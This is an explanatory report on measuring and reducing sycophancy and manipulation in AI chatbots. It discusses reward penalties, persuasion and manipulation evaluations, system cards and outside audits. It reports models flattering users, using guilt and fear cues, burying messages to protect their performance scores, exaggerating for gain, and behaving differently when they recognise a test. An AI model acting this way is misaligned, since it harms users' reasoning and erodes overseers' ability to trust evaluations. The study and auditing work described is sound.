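### Training a model to flatter less

Refusing to spread a conspiracy theory is a fairly clear task. Sycophancy is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary politeness and because training on users' ratings rewards it. The simplest remedy is to change what training rewards.

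Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. One reply praises it, and users would give that reply 0.8 out of 1. Another points out that the plan has no customers, and users would give it 0.7. A separate model scores the replies for sycophancy, 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The developer subtracts some multiple, w, of that score:

reward = user rating − w × sycophancy score

With w = 0, the flattering reply scores 0.8 and the frank reply scores 0.7, so training makes flattering replies more common. With w = 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.45 and the frank reply scores 0.65. The frank reply scores higher whenever w is above about 0.17.

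OpenAI used a similar penalty for GPT-5, according to the model's system card, the safety report released with it in August 2025. The company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in replies to free users and 75 per cent less common in replies to paying users.

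OpenAI also trained against emotional reliance. Its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, which gave the estimate of 0.15 per cent of users showing heightened attachment, also measured the effect of a model update. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of replies meeting the company's standard rose from 50 to 97 per cent. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The two results have different starting points, but automated tests may also overstate the progress of a model whose developer used similar tests to improve it.

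A model can score better on tests without behaving better. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, safety training improved a model's scores but did little to stop it manipulating susceptible users. OpenAI's results are also limited because the company tested its own model and measured replies rather than what happened to the people who read them.

The problem persisted a year later. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. OpenAI gave no figures for the effect.

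Removing flattering language may also miss the more harmful part of sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement swayed people even without a warm tone, and in the number puzzle the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. A model could stop praising users and still tell them only what supports their view. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe clearer guidance added to the Spec in August on how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which comes closer to the problem.

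Researchers can also reduce a model's warmth directly. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector could make a model both colder and less sycophantic. But the coldest version left some people feeling worse after saying goodbye, so making every chatbot colder would be a crude way to make them more honest.

### True statements that mislead

A model trained never to state a falsehood could still mislead people. A chatbot could truthfully tell someone that planes leave long white trails, that governments have secretly experimented on their own citizens, and that some scientists have proposed spraying particles to cool the planet. These facts don't show that anyone is spraying chemicals to control behaviour, but together they make it sound more likely.

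In the conspiracy experiments, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories it promoted by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, about as much as it did overall. The corresponding figure for the model told to be accurate was 5.1 points. Checking claims one at a time would miss much of the problem, as it would with the truthful but sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

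A developer can respond by judging the whole argument, including what it leaves out. Anthropic's constitution sets this standard in writing by forbidding false impressions created by selective truths, and GPT-5.2 mostly met it in practice, since it argued against theories it had been instructed to promote. The standard is easier to apply when the evidence clearly favours one side. On a question such as whether a city should charge cars to enter the centre, there may be no correct conclusion for the model to protect. A rule could reasonably require only that the model mention the main considerations on the other side, at least when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided case.

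### Refusals and legitimate advocacy

A model that refuses to persuade would also refuse charities, campaigners and grant applicants. If 1,000 people each brought a conspiracy theory like those in the experiments, about 910 of the theories would be false, 20 would be true and the rest would be unclear, so refusing to argue for any of them would do far more good than harm. The proportions are very different for disputed political questions, and a company whose model refused one side more often than the other would itself be influencing public opinion.

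OpenAI takes this objection seriously. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts users' autonomy and intellectual freedom ahead of having models decide what is good for society. By that standard, GPT-5.2's tendency to argue the opposite case is more troubling than a plain refusal. GPT-5.2 was right about nearly all of these theories, but a model that did the same when it was wrong would push people away from the truth.

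Much of the conflict disappears if the rules distinguish between the person making the request and the person being persuaded. Someone who asks for a one-sided essay knows it is one-sided, while someone talking to a chatbot that has hidden instructions to persuade them doesn't know the chatbot is taking a side. A model could write the essay and still refuse to hold the covert conversation, which is roughly the distinction in Anthropic's rules. The distinction is imperfect, since the person who requested the essay can publish it under a false name. But readers can put the essay down, show it to a friend or look for a reply, and its text doesn't change in response to what they say.

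### Models that anyone can alter

None of this restrains someone who controls the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may let people remove any safeguards its developer trained into it. People who run romance scams with mid-sized open models have no reason to leave those safeguards in place. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training it further.

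Keeping the weights private helps, but not completely. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights, yet Costello and colleagues used a version whose safeguards had been stripped out by further training. (They needn't have bothered, because the standard version was just as willing to promote conspiracy theories.)

Google DeepMind argues that very expensive security isn't justified for models that can manipulate people, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That seems reasonable for political propaganda, where the effect of a conversation is often small after a few months. It is less convincing for scams, since a victim can lose their savings in an afternoon.

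Norms for the large companies' own products are still worth having, because much of the influence described so far happens without an attacker. The analysts' coding agent had preferences nobody had assigned it, and GPT-4o flattered people because its training had rewarded flattery. Most people use chatbots as the company supplies them, so correcting these faults in the product itself would reach far more people than a warning each user has to read and remember.

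### The cost of displeasing users

Companies may not want to correct these faults if users prefer the model as it is. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, slightly more than half picked the sycophantic chatbot over two franker ones. Naveed and Fain found that putting accuracy first made a model more reliable but less satisfying to talk to. A company that corrects these faults alone could lose customers to a competitor with a more agreeable model.

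Google DeepMind's framework allows for competition in a different way. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company can consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add less danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company applied it, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to strengthen its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, also criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

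A reputation for honesty may also be valuable to companies, but the two examples that suggest this depended on people noticing that something was wrong. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and the voters who spent eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it. In the conspiracy experiments, the people whom the model had misled trusted AI more than before.

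## How a model's non-manipulation could be measured

People often trust a chatbot more after it has misled them, so a company can't tell from customer satisfaction whether its model manipulates people. Someone has to test the model, either by inspecting what it writes or by measuring its effects on the people it talks to.

### Propensity and efficacy

To measure propensity, researchers draw up a list of manipulative techniques, which they call cues, and count the responses that contain any of them:

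propensity = responses with at least one manipulative cue / all responses

Suppose a phone company reviews 40 replies from its chat assistant. Five contain a false deadline, and a sixth contains both a false deadline and a guilt trip. The propensity is 6/40, or 15 per cent, because a reply with two cues counts only once.

Measuring efficacy requires a control group. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a customer keeps the insurance, researchers often express efficacy as an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 customers keep the insurance after talking to the assistant, and 25 of 100 keep it after reading a leaflet:

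odds ratio = (40/60) / (25/75) = 2

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the assistant did no better than the leaflet. An odds ratio of 2 here means that customers were 1.6 times as likely to keep the insurance (40 per cent against 25 per cent), not twice as likely.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

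Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, it concerned a policy such as police use of facial recognition, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements they preferred. About a third, the control group, then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions also called for manipulative cues, while the other prohibited deception. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

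The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings, and sowing doubt about their own perception. An AI judge checked every response in the public policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. Even at the lower rate, many people could encounter a cue. If every reply had an independent 8.8 per cent chance of containing one, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the actual share lower.

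The judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but agreed with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time on difficult ones. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a cue, since people differ on when a warning becomes an exaggerated appeal to fear. However, false alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8 per cent, because the judge found cues in only 1.9 per cent of responses when a model simply had to help a simulated user reach a decision.

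The table covers people who started out neutral or leaning towards the side that Gemini or the cards argued for. Their view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened after cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| After Gemini with a covert goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
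| After Gemini with instructions to manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Odds ratio, covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Odds ratio, instructions to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |

The largest odds ratio comes from 316 people in finance whose view strengthened and 328 whose view did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the control group:

(316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76

By this measure Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, yet a larger share of people strengthened their view in health than in finance. The health ratio is low because the cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, worked so well there. The odds ratios therefore show how much better Gemini did than one-sided cards. Measuring how far it moved people overall would have required a group that read nothing. Gemini may also have been less persuasive in health, where participants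 found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

Gemini influenced some actions too. In finance, 62 per cent of people who talked to the manipulative version staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In health, neither version detectably affected what people did.

Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, even though those views had strengthened less. The comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions. They are still a good reason not to assume that a UK result holds in India.

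### Why counting cues is not enough

In the public policy studies, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it did not change significantly more minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how effectively it manipulates people.

That doesn't show that the cues had no effect. The difference between the 56 and 55 per cent in the table has a margin of error of about five points, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier Google report, which found no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. On average, the odds of changing someone's mind had roughly doubled, but the margins of error were too wide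 to establish a difference.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show which of these cues change beliefs.

A test that only counts cues would therefore rate one version of Gemini as far more manipulative than the other, although the two had similar effects on opinion. It would also pass a model that changed people's minds with a one-sided selection of facts without using any listed cue, so a low count is poor evidence that a model has little influence. Counting is still worthwhile, because a guilt trip is a process harm even if Dana ignores it, and a company can count cues before releasing a model.

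Measuring only how often a model changes minds has the opposite fault, because good arguments change minds too. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments with or without a manipulative cue, which would isolate the cue's effect without anyone having to guess from the transcript which sentence persuaded them. If 30 of 100 customers kept their insurance after hearing the facts, and 42 of another 100 did after hearing the same facts and a false deadline, the deadline would account for 12 of the 42.

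### Tests without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically try to talk participants into violence. Many tests therefore use fixed prompts or simulated users.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to elicit six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Three of the models judged all the answers. The behaviours appeared in 48 per cent of conversations on average, from 30 per cent for the best model to 61 per cent for the worst. Because the prompts were designed to provoke these behaviours, the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

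The averages also hide large differences between categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, but it altered the meaning of texts 84 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4o, whose overall rate was much higher. One of the six categories, producing harmful content, isn't necessarily manipulation of the user. The judges may also have been biased, since Gemini was more lenient than the other two when Google models favoured Google. All 14 models are now old.

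The Attempt to Persuade Eval counts persuasion attempts instead of successes. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from harmless opinions to incitement to mass murder. A separate model judged whether each reply was an attempt, and agreed with human raters 84 per cent of the time. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 extremely harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its training had evidently covered requests for help with a crime better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

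In their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever attempted persuasion on these topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly, and about 25 per cent when set to reason at length. When two sentences were removed from the prompt, including one that described the exercise as research, the rate was 75 per cent. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on settings that most users never see.

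The test shows whether a model will obey someone who wants to use it against others, but not whether it would manipulate people without such an instruction. It also counts an argument about which dessert is best as an attempt, whether the argument is honest or not.

### Rankings that change with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found little sign that manipulativeness is a stable trait, so one good test may not be enough to rank models. The study ran six models through 13,590 simulated scenarios in six settings: selling a product and answering a buyer's questions about it, bargaining, arguing the false side of a debate, sitting on a committee, sharing resources with a village, and sorting someone's email.

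The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings and compared each pair of rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the two match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be due to chance, though an average over ten pairs is harder to dismiss. The rankings may also disagree partly because the settings measured different things. The debates measured how far simulated jurors changed their minds, which is closer to efficacy, and the village measured how little the model contributed to a common fund, which is selfish but not obviously manipulative. Either way, a company can't use a good result in one setting to claim that its model is safe in the others.

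The same problem affects comparisons of persuasiveness with real people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. On immigration, the models in the first experiment raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

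Chen and colleagues report a stable ranking, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. It looks less stable when the results of their second experiment are separated by instruction. The figures show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side:

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to rely on information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
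| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 went from first place to last. The margins of error are wide, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also became less persuasive with the same instruction in the first experiment. Whether telling models to use facts makes them more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, therefore seems to depend on the model. In the transcripts, conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people to take concrete action were more persuasive.

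Neither table column measures fairness. Claude may have led one of them because it argued better or because it argued less honestly. The researchers also measured opinions only right after the conversation.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company ran it on a version with reduced safety training, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. That version outperformed Claude Opus 5 but fell a little short of Claude Mythos 5.1. In long conversations, the released model did worse than its predecessor at handling requests for help with influence operations.

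Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test measures success against simulated targets and appears saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

These results concern what a malicious customer could do with the model, so they are of little use to someone who wants to know whether Claude will steer them while they plan a holiday. Results on flattery and political even-handedness are more relevant, but those in a system card are the company's measurements of its own product.

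Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during behavioural tests and judged that, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. If awareness mostly improves behaviour, a model could manipulate customers more often than it manipulates testers.

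### Intent without mind-reading

None of these tests shows whether a model intends to manipulate anyone, and Zaman and colleagues say they make no claims about intentions. Intent may not matter when deciding whether Dana needs protection, but it matters more when predicting what a model will do in a new situation, because a model that pleads with users out of habit will probably respond to retraining differently from one that pleads because it has learned that pleading works.

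Micah Carroll, who also worked on the experiment with "gameable" users, and colleagues proposed four criteria for manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). The criteria are whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether it behaves as though it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

Each criterion needs different evidence. An auditor can look for incentives in the training process, such as the rewards OpenAI gave GPT-4o for users' approval. Experiments can test for harm, and surveys can show whether people noticed the influence. Intent is the hardest to measure, but researchers can change what a tactic would achieve and see whether the model still uses it.

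Zaman and colleagues did this in one setting, where two copies of a model divided 100 tokens according to how much each said it valued them, so exaggerating brought a larger share. When the researchers added a penalty so high that exaggerating could never bring a net gain, five of the six models almost stopped. The sixth, Llama 3.3, exaggerated about as often as before. Whatever was happening inside them, the five behaved as though they had been lying for gain, which is roughly what Carroll's criterion for intent would require.

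The criteria are more useful for describing a case than for scoring a model. Carroll and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough to count as manipulation. An app that openly begs its users to stay would also not meet the covertness criterion, even though it is manipulating them.

### Facts the model leaves out

The eight cues in Google DeepMind's studies do not include omitting a relevant fact. A judge looks for cues in the text a model wrote, so there is no passage to flag when the model leaves a fact out.

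Researchers can test for omission if they know beforehand what the model should mention. In Zaman and colleagues' email setting, the model sorted 20 messages for a product manager. A hidden instruction stated that passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against the model's performance. The researchers measured how much more often the model buried those messages than others that also deserved attention. When the instructions permitted this, the difference was 72 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Llama's difference was still 20 points when the instructions forbade it to let the topic affect its decisions.

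The same approach could work for advice. Suppose experts list ten facts in favour of Dana's insurance and ten against it. With neutral instructions, the assistant mentions eight from each list. With the company's sales instructions, it still mentions eight in favour but only three against. Every sentence is true and no cue appears, but the assistant mentions five fewer unfavourable facts. Someone has to choose the 20 facts, which raises Noggle's problem again, that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant. Choosing them is manageable for phone insurance but much harder for a quarrel between sisters.

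### Effects that take months

Google DeepMind's studies and Chen and colleagues' experiments measured people's opinions in the same session as the conversation. Such tests probably overstate the lasting effect on political opinions, because most of these changes fade within months. They could understate attachment, which grew over the four-week companionship trial even as people's enjoyment of the warm versions declined.

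Few companies will delay a release for months to wait for trial results. They could instead release the model but keep a randomly chosen group of consenting users on the previous version, then compare the two groups' reliance, spending and contact with other people after three months and after a year. A company would learn of a problem only after many people had encountered it, but still sooner than it would from lawsuits.

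### Would people stand by the change?

Another possible test is to tell people how a chatbot influenced them and ask whether they still hold the view it gave them. Someone who learned a relevant fact can usually say so and keep the view, while someone who gave in to an invented deadline may want to reconsider.

Participants in Google DeepMind's studies learned what had happened to them from a video and a written explanation with a quiz, but only after the researchers had taken their final measurements of belief. The nearest evidence on the effect of such a disclosure comes from two experiments. In one, after learning that a chatbot's suggestion of a book was sponsored, few people gave the book up. In the other, people whom a chatbot had talked into a conspiracy theory dropped it after a debriefing, but they also heard a rebuttal of the false claims, so the result doesn't show what disclosure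 alone would have done.

A better experiment would tell people how the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, without adding any new argument, and would include people it had persuaded fairly. Suppose 90 of 100 people persuaded by sound evidence keep their new view after learning about the instructions, compared with 55 of 100 persuaded by exaggerated fear. Some people in both groups will give up the view only because they dislike hearing that a machine had an agenda, and the fairly persuaded group shows how many. The 35-person gap between the groups would measure influence that people reject once they understand it.

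Continued agreement would be harder to interpret. The data analysts who followed Anthropic's coding agent could justify their choices afterwards, often with the agent's own arguments, and might well have stood by those choices after hearing about the coin toss. People may also endorse plainly manipulative influence. The woman whose friends secretly kept her from an evening of martinis might thank them. A high rate of endorsement suggests that people don't feel wronged, which is relevant to how much protection they need, but it can't show that the model didn't interfere with their reasoning.

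### Matched prompts from opposite sides

People disagree about the right answer to many questions, but testers can still check whether a model treats both sides alike. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they take, such as one asking for the best case for road charges and another asking for the best case against them. If one essay is confident and detailed and the other is half as long and full of caveats, the model is favoring one side.

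This also works for sycophancy. Suppose testers take 100 quarrels and describe each one twice, once from each person's point of view. A model sides with the person telling the story in 80 of the first versions and 75 of the second. Even if the overlap is as small as possible, it must have told both people that they were right in at least 55 quarrels:

80 + 75 − 100 = 55

This test doesn't require anyone to decide who was right, so it avoids the main weakness of comparing models' answers with the verdicts of strangers online. Two people can both have a point, so the prompts should ask about something that can't be true of both, such as who owes the other an apology first.

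Equal treatment is the wrong standard when the evidence is lopsided. A model could meet it by arguing equally well for and against a false conspiracy theory, or by using guilt trips on both sides. Equal effort may also produce unequal effects. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one, but each position was presented to people who initially opposed it, so the two audiences were different people. Comparing the effects fairly would require similar listeners as well as matched prompts.

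### Outside audits of deployed chatbots

Developers usually test a model by itself, but people use it through a product that adds a system prompt, memory and sometimes advertising. A different company may have built that product. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots.

Outside auditors can open accounts and behave like customers. Researchers have done this by saying goodbye to six companion apps and by posing as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. This shows auditors what a user sees, but their conversations are artificial, and simulated users can distort the results. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini produced manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones, perhaps partly because the researchers could give it harsher instructions when no person was at risk.

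Volunteers can also share their real conversations. A model is less likely to mistake these for a test, but people who feel harmed have more reason to volunteer, so the sample is likely to overrepresent them. The least biased source is a random sample of the company's own records. To protect users' privacy, auditors could run their detection software on the company's computers and take away only the totals. The auditors, not the company, would need to choose the sample and the questions.

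No audit can show that a model never manipulates. If auditors find nothing wrong in a random sample of conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below a limit:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of conversations

After 500 clean conversations, the upper limit on the rate of manipulation is 0.6 per cent. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that would allow up to 6,000 manipulative ones. Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in one in 1,300 ordinary conversations with Claude. Auditors would need about 3,900 conversations for a good chance of finding even one example of a problem that rare. These figures also assume that the auditors recognise manipulation whenever they see it.

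Random samples are especially likely to miss a model that manipulates only a few susceptible people. Auditors should therefore also pose as users who seem lonely, dependent or easily led, and compare the answers they get with those given to more guarded users who ask the same questions.

Auditors should also keep some of their prompts secret. Kran and colleagues suggest that developers train models on DarkBench to remove the behaviours it detects. That may improve the models, but a model's score on prompts it has trained on is weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Audits also need repeating after each update, because a clean result for one release may not hold for the next. Kowal and colleagues tested successive releases of Gemini Pro over about a year and found that the rate of harmful persuasion rose and fell sharply.
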